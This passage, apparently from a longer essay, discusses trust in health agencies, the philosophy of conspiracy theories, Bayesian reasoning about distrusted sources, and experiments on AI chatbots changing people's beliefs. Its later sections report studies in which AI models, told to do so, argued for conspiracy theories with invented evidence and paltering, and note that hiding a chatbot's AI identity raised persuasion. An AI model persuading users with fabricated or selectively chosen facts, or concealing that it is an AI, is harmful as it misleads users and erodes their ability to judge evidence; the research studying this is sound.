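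The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and withhold trust from others, rather than simply to trust more. She has since described trustworthiness as competence, honesty and reliability in a particular task, and says that institutions should give people checkable evidence of it. On this view, falling trust in the CDC is a problem only if the agency deserves more trust than it now gets. A user might also reasonably trust an agency to count deaths accurately but not to admit its mistakes.

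### Whether to judge conspiracy theories one by one

Philosophers disagree about whether being a conspiracy theory counts against a claim. Generalists such as Quassim Cassam think it does. His 2019 book *Conspiracy Theories* argues that the theories people usually mean by the term are speculative, amateurish and unlikely to be true, and that their main function is political propaganda. Particularists, including Matthew Dentith, Lee Basham and Charles Pigden, think we should judge each theory on its own evidence. Pigden points out that history is full of conspiracies, so anyone who refused to believe in them would have to reject much of the historical record.

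Real plots are common because secrecy is useful. Dentith and Keeley observe in *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories* that people plot in secret when acting openly seems less likely to succeed. Official accounts can themselves describe a conspiracy. For example, the US government says that Timothy McVeigh and two associates secretly planned the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

According to The Philosophers' Magazine, particularists also argue that conspiracy theorising helps the public keep a check on people in power, and that the danger lies in treating it as a sickness. An extreme example of the response they fear is a 2009 article by the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on the causes and cures of conspiracy theories. Hagen (2022), in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*, considers the article significant mostly because of Sunstein's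 prominence. Sunstein and Vermeule suggested, among other things, that government agents could join online groups, sometimes anonymously, to undermine the theories from inside, which would itself have been a conspiracy.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. On a broad definition, conspiracy theories include Watergate and many other crimes, so knowing that a theory belongs to the category is little help in judging whether it is true. Cassam uses a narrower definition, and theories that fit it are probably false much more often. Suppose only one in a hundred theories of some kind is true. A new theory of that kind then starts at odds of 1 to 99, and evidence that favours it by 10 to 1 raises its probability to about 9%. Generalists are right that the low starting point matters, though good enough evidence can overcome it, as particularists argue.

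### Keeley's argument about spreading distrust

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, found no feature that separates the conspiracy theories worth believing from the rest before anyone looks at the evidence. He had hoped to copy David Hume's argument that nobody should believe reports of miracles, but gave up because some conspiracies, unlike miracles, have turned out to be real. Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to fund Nicaraguan rebels, had every feature he listed as typical of bad theories.

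Keeley thinks conspiracy theories attract people because they explain what he calls errant data, facts that the official account leaves out or seems to contradict. After the Oklahoma City bombing, early news reports suggested that the federal firearms agency had received a warning, and none of its employees were in the building when the bomb went off. McVeigh also drove away in a car without licence plates, which seems careless for someone who had planned such an attack. A theory in which the agency knew about the plot and then framed McVeigh explains all three. But even a correct account should leave some data unexplained, because some of the data are wrong.

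He also denies that conspiracy theorists are at fault for making their theories impossible to disprove. Physicists can assume that neutrinos aren't trying to avoid detection, but investigators can't assume this about a president. Richard Nixon did try to mislead his investigators, who might have ended their inquiry too early if they had been required to drop any theory the evidence seemed to contradict. Missing evidence can also be hard to interpret, as with the MK-Ultra files that Helms ordered destroyed.

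According to Keeley, the problem is that distrust has to spread. Suppose someone believes the firearms agency covered up its own failure. The FBI investigated and reported no cover-up, so the believer has to include the FBI in the plot, and then the journalists who must have come across the story. Each addition makes the theory less plausible. A person who keeps going will eventually distrust so many institutions that they have no grounds for believing anything they haven't seen for themselves. Keeley's example is Holocaust denial, which requires a plot so large that the people behind it could have faked nearly any other event in modern history.

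As a rough illustration, if ten organisations independently examined a real cover-up and each had a 50% chance of keeping quiet about it, all ten would keep quiet in about one case in a thousand. But if all ten relied on the same falsified file, their silence would be no better evidence against a cover-up than the silence of one.

Basham's main objection is that Keeley assumes what he needs to show. It would be very inconvenient if most institutions were dishonest, but that is not evidence that they are honest. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) argues more narrowly that only theories about plots with a pervasive influence on public institutions require such general distrust. Theories about Tuskegee and MK-Ultra did not require it.

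Together, these arguments help distinguish between versions of the vaccine user's suspicion. One version is that managers at a single company knew about a rare side effect and delayed telling regulators. This would take only a few people and a motive, and someone who believes it can still trust hospitals, universities and most of the press. Another version is that the vaccines have killed more people than the disease and every health agency has hidden it. Regulators in dozens of countries, some hostile to each other, would have to take part, along with the officials who register deaths and life insurers. Keeley's argument is a strong reason to reject this second version, but not to reject the first without investigating it.

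### What an agency's word is worth to someone who distrusts it

An agency's statement that a vaccine is safe is no evidence to someone who thinks the agency would call any vaccine safe, but distrust can be partial. Suppose the user is 70% sure that the vaccines are dangerous, and an agency then says they are safe. The effect on her belief depends on how often she thinks the agency would say "safe" if the vaccines were safe, and how often she thinks it would say so if they were dangerous.

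| Says "safe" if they are safe | Says "safe" if they are dangerous | Likelihood ratio for danger | Her belief in danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.95 | 69% |
| 95% | 20% | 0.21 | 33% |
| 80% | 95% | 1.19 | 73% |

In the first row, she thinks the agency would nearly always call the vaccines safe. Her odds on danger begin at 7 to 3, and after the announcement she multiplies them by 0.90/0.95 and gets about 2.2 to 1, or 69%. In the second row, she starts from the same odds and follows the same rule, but she thinks the agency would usually admit a danger, so the same announcement makes her think the vaccines are probably safe.

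In the third row, the announcement makes her more worried. She might think that an agency with something to hide would almost always insist that the vaccines are safe, while one with nothing to hide would often publish a cautious list of side effects instead.

A chatbot that keeps quoting the agency to the user in the first row gives her hardly any reason to change her mind. Bringing her belief below 50% would take 16 independent statements of this kind, and the agency's statements aren't independent, because the same officials describe the same data.

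Evidence that doesn't depend on the agency can move her much further. Suppose researchers in another country compare the medical records of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and she thinks they have a 95% chance of reporting that the vaccines are safe if that is true and a 20% chance if it isn't. A report that the vaccines are safe would take her from 70% to 33%, and a second, independent one would take her to 9%. This works only if she believes the researchers would have reported a danger even if the agency wanted to hide it. Which evidence an actual reply could use depends on what she is willing to trust.

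Her 90% figure is also open to challenge. It means that the agency would call a dangerous vaccine safe nine times out of ten. In 1999 the CDC stopped recommending RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, about a year after its approval, because some infants had developed a blocked bowel. In April 2021 the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration paused use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six cases of a rare blood clot in nearly seven million doses. An agency that hid nine dangers out of ten probably wouldn't have done either. She could reply that giving up one of several vaccines is easier than admitting the whole programme was a mistake, and this would justify some remaining doubt. But 90% would be hard to defend after considering these cases, which are the kind of evidence of trustworthiness that O'Neill thinks people need.

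### How the same evidence can push people apart

People with opposite views sometimes both become more confident after seeing the same evidence. Psychologists call this belief polarisation and have often taken it as proof of irrationality. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became surer of their original opinion.

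*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that two people who reason correctly can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. In one example, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and also 80% sure that most experts believe it doesn't. She assumes that if the experts are right, each study has a 90% chance of pointing to the truth, but that if they are wrong, their bias makes each study no better than a coin toss. Two studies will therefore disagree 50% of the time if the experts are wrong, but only 18% of the time if they are right. Since Alice thinks the experts are probably wrong if the death penalty deters crime and probably right if it doesn't, a disagreement between two studies is evidence for her side. After seeing two studies disagree, her belief that it deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, while that of Bob, who starts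 with the opposite opinions, falls from 20% to 12%.

If two people disagree only about how likely a claim is, any piece of evidence will push them both in the same direction. For it to push them in opposite directions, they must also disagree about something that bears on the evidence. According to CAS LMU, a research centre at the University of Munich, a small difference in how reliable they think their sources are can be enough.

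Jern and his co-authors claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment can't rule out reasoning like Alice's. They tested the idea by asking 417 people to diagnose a fictional patient from two contradictory test results. Some participants had background figures that made one result much more believable, which should have made them surer of their first diagnosis. When the researchers also reminded them that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% became surer, compared with 22% of a control group who had the same reminder but no such reason to become surer. Without the reminder, participants were again more likely than the control group to become surer, but the most common response was to become less sure.

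In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky applied the same approach to distrust of scientists. They told some of their 325 American and 400 Australian participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Acceptance of human-caused warming rose on average, but among Americans who strongly supported free markets, both acceptance and trust in climate scientists fell. In Australia, free-market supporters moved towards the scientists' view more than other people did.

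Cook and Lewandowsky then worked out what assumptions would make these reactions rational. In their model, an American who rejects human-caused warming and distrusts climate scientists sees an 84% chance that the scientists would agree even if they were wrong, perhaps because they collude or copy each other. The figure for Australians is 48%. In the American model, the chance of such agreement is below 5% if warming is real and the scientists are untrustworthy, so hearing about the consensus counts against warming, as in the third row of the table above. This last estimate is shaky because few people believe both that warming is real and that the scientists are untrustworthy.

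The backfire effect in this study was small and limited to a small group. Another American experiment, by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, found the opposite: conservatives moved further towards the scientists' view than liberals did. More recent tests in 27 countries found that such messages mainly correct people's estimates of how much scientists agree, and that they work better among people with less trust in climate scientists. Most people who say they distrust scientists therefore still learn something from what scientists say. The user who thinks an agency would say "safe" almost regardless of the facts is probably unusual, and a chatbot shouldn't assume that everyone who complains about the official line thinks this way.

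### Where reasonable distrust ends

Someone who discounts every source that disagrees with her can't find out that she is wrong. If she gives each contrary report a likelihood ratio of 1 and each favourable report a higher one, her confidence can only rise. Each step might look reasonable, since any single source could be corrupt, but her conclusion no longer depends on the facts.

Probability theory offers a test for this. If hearing "safe" makes her more worried, then not hearing it must make her less worried. With the numbers in the third row of the table, if the agency declined to call the vaccines safe, her belief that they are dangerous should fall from 70% to 37%. A reasonable sceptic can therefore say what would reassure her. A user who would take a denial as proof of a cover-up and an admission as proof of danger breaks the rule, because she becomes more suspicious whatever the agency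 does.

Distrust of an institution is also not evidence for any particular rival claim. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives no reason to think it is freezing outside. If the agency's word is worthless, the user should go back to what she believed before she heard it, and she would still need some other reason to be 70% sure that the vaccines are dangerous. The agency's critics may be unreliable too. If she doubts drug companies because they profit from vaccines, she should have similar doubts about a website that sells vaccine "detox" pills.

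People who spread health misinformation often claim that the authorities are suppressing the truth, which turns the lack of official support for a claim into a reason to believe it. Kuru and Zhang (2026), in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, tested this tactic on 900 adults in Singapore in January 2024. Most participants read a false message about the risks of COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food, written either in plain language or with made-up statistics and a scientific tone. Half of these messages ended with a paragraph claiming, with capital letters and exclamation marks, that the media and drug companies were censoring the facts. A comparison group read about the rules of baseball.

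Kuru and Zhang expected the accusation to make the messages more convincing, but it made them less credible. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the scientific-looking message scored 0.09 higher than the plain one when neither contained the accusation, and about the same as the text on baseball. When the scientific-looking message included the accusation, its lead over the plain message fell to 0.03 and was no longer statistically significant. Overall, none of the vaccine messages clearly changed how risky people thought the vaccines were or whether they intended to have one. Most readers seem to have treated the claim of censorship as a reason for doubt, although the shouting style may have put them off more than the claim itself.

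The possible exception is the group most like the distrustful user, people who scored high on what Kuru and Zhang call scientific populism. They measured it with statements such as "Scientists are in cahoots with politics and business". In this group, the scientific-looking vaccine message was associated with a lower intention to get vaccinated when it included the accusation, but with a higher intention when it didn't. Nobody predicted the higher intention, and it is hard to explain. The vaccine result remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, while a similar result for modified food did not, and Kuru and Zhang call both provisional. Singapore also has high trust in institutions and tightly regulated media, so accusations of censorship might be more persuasive in the United States, where half the public doubts the CDC's recommendations.

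## Do people respond to good reasons or to persuasive text?

A user who distrusts an agency will learn very little from another of its announcements, but evidence from elsewhere could change her mind. A chatbot can supply that evidence, but its messages are also long, fluent and polite, and some people regard it as neutral. Any of these features might persuade her too. If the evidence persuades her, the conversation passes the first of the four tests of epistemic autonomy, that the user can see and weigh the reasons. If she gives up her suspicion because the chatbot was friendly or wrote a great deal, it could have led her to a false belief just as easily.

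Experiments now show fairly clearly that people respond more to evidence than to friendliness or format. But they are much worse at telling sound evidence from unsound during the conversation.

### Taking the dialogue apart

To find out why their 2024 dialogues had worked, Costello and colleagues removed features and measured how the effect changed. In the first of two experiments in *Just the Facts*, they randomly assigned 1,290 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory to one of eight versions of a dialogue with GPT-4. The standard version closely followed the 2024 procedure.

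| Version | People | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
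| First rating came before participants set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed clearly from the standard one. The two changes to the rating procedure addressed the possibility that lower ratings in the original result meant only that participants had given up one detail of the theory, since the sentence they rated often included their own evidence. Belief fell just as much when the sentence left that evidence out.

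The AI without evidence still told people that their theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Another AI rated its opening messages as being as good at building rapport as the standard version's. Removing the evidence while keeping the warmth reduced the effect by about two thirds.

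The versions told to inform or to be brief put much less effort into building rapport, but belief fell at least as far. Across individual conversations, belief fell further when the AI offered more factual rebuttal or cited more sources, while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy were not clearly associated with larger or smaller falls. These differences between conversations are only correlational, because the AI adapted its approach to what each person had written. Participants who changed their minds mostly credited the facts and logic, although people don't always know what persuaded them.

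The experiment was too small to rule out modest differences between versions. Each comparison with the standard version had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the reduction could plausibly be zero or as much as 6 points. For each version with evidence, Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97% that it kept at least half of the standard effect. A developer who is open about a chatbot's aim can therefore expect to keep most of the benefit, but can't yet rule out losing some of it.

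The instruction to avoid evidence removed several things at once, including specific details, cited sources and logical argument. The experiment shows that people need at least one of these things to change their minds. Because nearly all the factual claims in such dialogues are true, the experiment can't show whether false ones would have worked equally well.

### One message instead of a conversation

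In the second experiment, which had 903 new participants, belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue with GPT-5.2 and hardly changed after an unrelated chat. A third group read a single message that answered their own reasons but could not reply to it, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.

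Political opinions show a similar pattern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had AI models argue about 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation moved opinions 41% or 52% further than a 200-word message did, depending on the model, so the message alone had about two thirds of the conversation's effect.

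This is good news for autonomy. One worry is that chatbots can wear people down by answering each objection until they have none left, but most of the effect evidently doesn't depend on that. A single message is also easier to reread and check than a long exchange.

The effect also seems to depend on how people treat evidence. About 12 days after the first 2024 experiment, Costello's team asked participants how much they agreed with statements about evidence, including one that puts personal belief above contrary evidence. Those who were more willing to revise their beliefs had changed their minds more in the original conversation, by 3.7 points for each standard deviation in willingness. Scores were about the same in the comparison group, so it is less likely that being persuaded led people to describe themselves as open-minded. Even people with fairly low scores had lowered their belief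 by about 12 points relative to the comparison group.

In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, a quarter of participants said that most people close to them agreed with the theory. Their belief also fell, by 7.3 points more after the dialogue than after the unrelated chat. This is encouraging for a user whose family shares her suspicion of health agencies, though an online survey doesn't show how she would respond around her family.

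### Whether it matters who seems to be speaking

Belief fell even among people with little trust in AI, though by less. So thinking of machines as impartial can explain at most part of why people believe a chatbot's arguments.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether it matters who people think they are talking to. All 955 participants debated a belief with GPT-4o, but some were told they were talking to an expert. Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other claims that most experts reject, such as pseudoscience. Neither the expert label nor a more human tone made a detectable difference to these results. However, not everyone in the "expert" group accepted the label. In their comments afterwards, 45% described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

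The study closest to the vaccine example had a different result. For *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, Paul Ballot and colleagues recruited people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines. The 554 people in the final sample described a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, and most of them then debated it with Claude Sonnet 4. Belief fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Belief rose by about 1 point in a comparison group that talked about the fire service.

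The study's methods may explain part of the gap. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which could have left the more trusting participants in the human-label group. They also had the AI write in a human style under both labels, which may have seemed odd to people who were told it was an AI. But people may also be warier of AI on health than on moon landings, or warier than they were when Boissin's team did its study. Boissin warned that source effects may still matter in other settings, in an interview reported in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025).

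Participants who thought they were talking to a human also rated their partner as more neutral, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the larger fall in their belief. But the model wasn't neutral, because it was instructed to reduce their belief whether it was labeled a human or an AI. The participants who knew it was an AI and discounted what it told them judged it more accurately. A developer could probably make a health chatbot more persuasive by hiding that it is an AI, but the chatbot would then fail the test of being open about its aim.

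Warnings about bias also weaken the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) had Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The stronger of two such warnings reduced the change in belief by 28%. Among firm believers, 22% completely reversed their view after reading it, compared with 34% of those who read no warning. People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more, so they seem to have examined the arguments with more hostility instead of ignoring them.

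These studies suggest that a reply's effect depends mostly on its content and less on its apparent source. This is roughly how a sensible reasoner would respond. Someone who suspects a source of bias should discount its selection of facts without rejecting all of them.

### When the AI argues for the false theory

All of this is consistent with people following good reasons, because the AI was arguing for the truth in nearly every conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also had an AI argue for conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and had rated between 25 and 75, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. In three of the experiments, the AI's instructions allowed it to make up evidence for either side.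 An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true.

In the experiment with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The difference in size was well within the margin of error. The results were similar when the researchers removed most of the model's safeguards, with a rise of 13.6 points and a fall of 12.1. The safeguards made little difference because, even with them, the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

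Participants did not seem to notice that one side had the worse case. In the experiment with safeguards removed, they rated the arguments for the theory 4.1 out of 5 for strength on average, and the arguments against it 3.8. They also said the AI promoting the theory gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and they rated the two sides as equally unbiased. The ratings followed the same pattern with the ordinary model, although 23% of the checkable claims it made for the theories were false, compared with 5% of those it made against them. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and in the experiment with safeguards removed it rose more among people the AI had misled.

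Novelty and agreement may explain the higher ratings. Most people have already heard that the moon landing was real, so arguments that it was faked are more likely to be new to them. Participants had also picked theories they found partly credible, and an AI that supports someone's hunch seems more collaborative than one that argues against it. Even so, a user who judges an answer by how informative it feels would have preferred the misleading one.

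The truth did have some advantages. In the experiment with safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Participants in the last experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard arguments against their theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI was told to argue for the theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with three of the four models, and none of the increases was statistically significant. It fell by 21 points with the fourth model, which mostly argued against the theory anyway. Perhaps people apply a higher standard to what they tell others than to what they privately suspect.

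These participants were undecided, so the results may not apply to firm believers or sceptics, but they may well apply to the many Americans who told KFF that a vaccine myth was "probably" true or "probably" false.

### Telling the model to be truthful

The third experiment instructed GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, and no longer allowed it to invent evidence. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 4.6 points, down from 11.9. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 11.0 points, about as much as before. False claims in favour of the theories fell from 23% of the total to 6%.

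Part of the improvement came from the model not trying to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model tried to promote the theory with accurate claims, and belief still rose 64% as much as it had with the unrestricted model.

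Like the simulated chatbot that never lied, the model could still mislead by choosing which truths to tell. Psychologists call this paltering. When Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for the theory still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because it comes from comparing people recruited at different times. Participants averaged 59 years old in the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o and 48 in the later experiment with the truthfulness instruction, which had no separate preregistered plan. A fairer test would recruit one group and randomly assign participants to a model with or without the instruction. Still, the change in the model's claims is large, and the effect of arguing against the theories stayed about the same, so differences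 between the samples probably aren't the main explanation.

The fourth experiment tested four newer models, with permission to invent evidence restored and each company's normal safeguards in place.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims when told to promote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
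| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | not given | 21% | 4% |

When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 16%. The other three models complied, and shifted people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had. Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini and Grok while making about half as many false claims, which is another sign that persuasion doesn't depend on lying.

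The researchers explicitly allowed the models to make things up, so the high rates of falsehood don't describe what users of these products normally see. But a company or campaign could get similar results from three of the four models simply by asking. The fourth resisted the request, which shows that a developer can build a capable model that does so. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro during the experiment, so findings about particular models go out of date quickly.

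People who had been misled did accept corrections. After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably given them false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o went through the false claims. With the ordinary model, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started. The same corrective conversation did not undo the effect of arguments against a theory, so people weren't merely agreeing with whichever AI spoke last. But ordinary users don't get this kind of correction, which came immediately and from a model that had the whole transcript and had been told what to look for.

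### More claims, accurate or not

Research on political persuasion helps explain why false arguments can be so persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective strategy was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

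The same instruction made some models less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The model seems to have kept producing claims after it had used up its accurate ones.

The errors themselves probably didn't make the AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

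Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found much the same in real elections. Their models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election, and moved voters more than video advertisements typically do. The models relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. According to Costello and colleagues, the models in the Canadian and Polish experiments became far less persuasive when the researchers removed their factual claims.

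In all three countries, models arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025) discuss this finding in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and Nature Asia (2025) quotes their warning that such uneven errors can persist even when models are instructed to be truthful. Such instructions can only make a model's claims match what it has learned, so they won't remove errors in what it learned.

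*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether listeners notice errors. The study compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved people's opinions on British policy 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching. With these limits, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

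Afterwards, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had almost no relationship with the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly linked to changes in their opinions. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so someone reading 37 claims had about 23 seconds to read and reply to each, which is too little time to check them.

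This emphasis on quantity is probably compatible with *Just the Facts*, where a version with a third fewer claims worked as well as the standard one. In the 2026 experiments, cutting the claims from 37 to 12 reduced the effect by 4.2 points. If the loss depends on the proportion of claims removed, the smaller cut in *Just the Facts*, from 26 to 18, would have lowered the effect by about 1.5 points, which that experiment had little chance of detecting.

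It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little weight, as independent evidence should. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument that answers a person's particular doubt. Or people might treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims on it. People are responding to reasons only in the first two cases. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations with their data.

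The effects of a single conversation fade, at least for opinions about policy. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This limits both the harm of one misleading conversation and the benefit of one accurate conversation.

### What users can't judge for themselves

How much a convincing argument should move someone depends on how the speaker came to make it. Suppose an honest chatbot examines a conspiracy theory fairly, and finds a convincing case against it 90% of the time if the theory is false and 10% of the time if it is true. A convincing case from this chatbot is then evidence against the theory, with a likelihood ratio of 9. Another chatbot has secret instructions to argue against whatever the user believes, and can always make the case sound convincing. Its argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the user would have heard it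 whether or not the theory was true.

A user who can't tell which chatbot she is talking to has to average over both. If she thinks they are equally likely, the likelihood ratio against the theory is

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.95 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.7

Starting from even odds, she should become 63% sure that the theory is false. If she knew the chatbot was honest, the same argument should make her 90% sure.

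Real participants were, on average, about as cautious as this user. In the experiment with safeguards removed, belief started at about 55 and moved up by 13.6 points or down by 12.1, which corresponds to likelihood ratios of about 1.8 and 1.6. The misleading AI persuaded them roughly as much as the accurate one did. Trusting AI did not help them tell the two apart either. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it pushed them, while frequent users of AI moved less.

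This fails the test that reliance should match reliability, and telling users to be more sceptical wouldn't fix it. If a user discounts every chatbot by the same amount, the dishonest ones mislead her less, but she also learns less from the honest ones. To do better, she needs to know whether hers is honest, and the conversation gives her very little evidence of that. Her ability to govern her own beliefs therefore depends partly on whether the developer has made the model honest, and on whether she has good reason to think so.

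To be honest with users, a chatbot has to choose facts fairly as well as state them accurately. A careful user can catch its invented claims by looking them up after the conversation, but confirming the true ones won't show her what it left out.

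## Can an answer be unbiased for someone who rejects the usual sources?

People disagree about what it means for an honest chatbot to choose its facts fairly. A user who asks for unbiased evidence about the COVID-19 vaccines might want the chatbot to keep its own view to itself, give both sides equal space, or weigh each claim by its evidence. She might also want it to apply the same standard to every claim, whichever side benefits. These requests lead to quite different replies.

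### Four meanings of "unbiased"

| Meaning | Reply about the medical risk | Reply about the cover-up |
|---|---|---|
| No stated view | People disagree about the risk, and the user must decide | People disagree about what officials knew |
| Equal space | A case that the vaccines are dangerous and an equally long case that they are safe | A case for a cover-up and an equally long case against it |
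| Weight by evidence | Serious harms exist but are rare, and heart inflammation in young men is among the best documented | Officials were sometimes slow or secretive, but there is no good evidence that they hid mass deaths |
| Same standard | Reports of harm and reports of benefit have to pass the same checks | A company's unsupported denial counts for as little as a critic's unsupported accusation |

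An AI can reasonably state no view when the question is about values, such as whether governments should make vaccination compulsory. On a factual question, stating no view amounts to passive sycophancy, and the AI may still choose which facts to present in a biased way.

Giving both sides equal space is fair when the evidence is close, but when it is lopsided, equal space creates false balance by making the sides look equally supported. Suppose ten independent studies look for a serious side effect, and each has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer. Nine find nothing and one finds a danger. Each study has a likelihood ratio of 4 (80% to 20%), and the one that found a danger cancels one of the others, so together they favour safety by 4^8, or about 65,000 to 1. Real studies share some of their flaws, so the true figure would be much lower. If a reply describes only one study from each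 side, the two cancel out and the user gets no evidence that the other eight studies favour safety.

Experiments have found that readers draw the wrong conclusion from this two-sided format. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke had students read news articles about the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Those who read a two-sided article were less certain that there is no link, and more likely to think experts were divided, than those who read only the evidence against a link. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler told people how many experts took each side of economic questions. Adding a comment from one expert on each side made it harder for people to tell questions on which most experts agreed from those on which experts were closely divided,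 even though they could see the numbers.

False balance therefore begins when the space a reply gives each side would mislead a reader about how strong the evidence is. A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake by treating the cover-up claim as if it were as settled as the medical one. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration proposed releasing its files on Pfizer's vaccine at 500 pages a month, which would have taken decades. The agency said it needed the time to remove private information, but a judge ordered it to release 55,000 pages a month. The episode is only weak evidence of a cover-up, since an agency with nothing to hide might well have made the same proposal, but a chatbot should still mention it to a user who asks about secrecy.

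Weighting by evidence avoids both mistakes, but someone has to decide how reliable each source is. If the chatbot rates the agencies as more reliable than a user does, she may think even a carefully weighted answer is biased, and she may be reasoning correctly from her beliefs.

She can more easily check whether the chatbot applies the same standard to both sides. If it dismisses a story about someone who fell ill after a vaccine dose, it should also dismiss a story about someone who died after refusing one. She can test this by asking about a story from each side, without first agreeing with the chatbot about vaccines.

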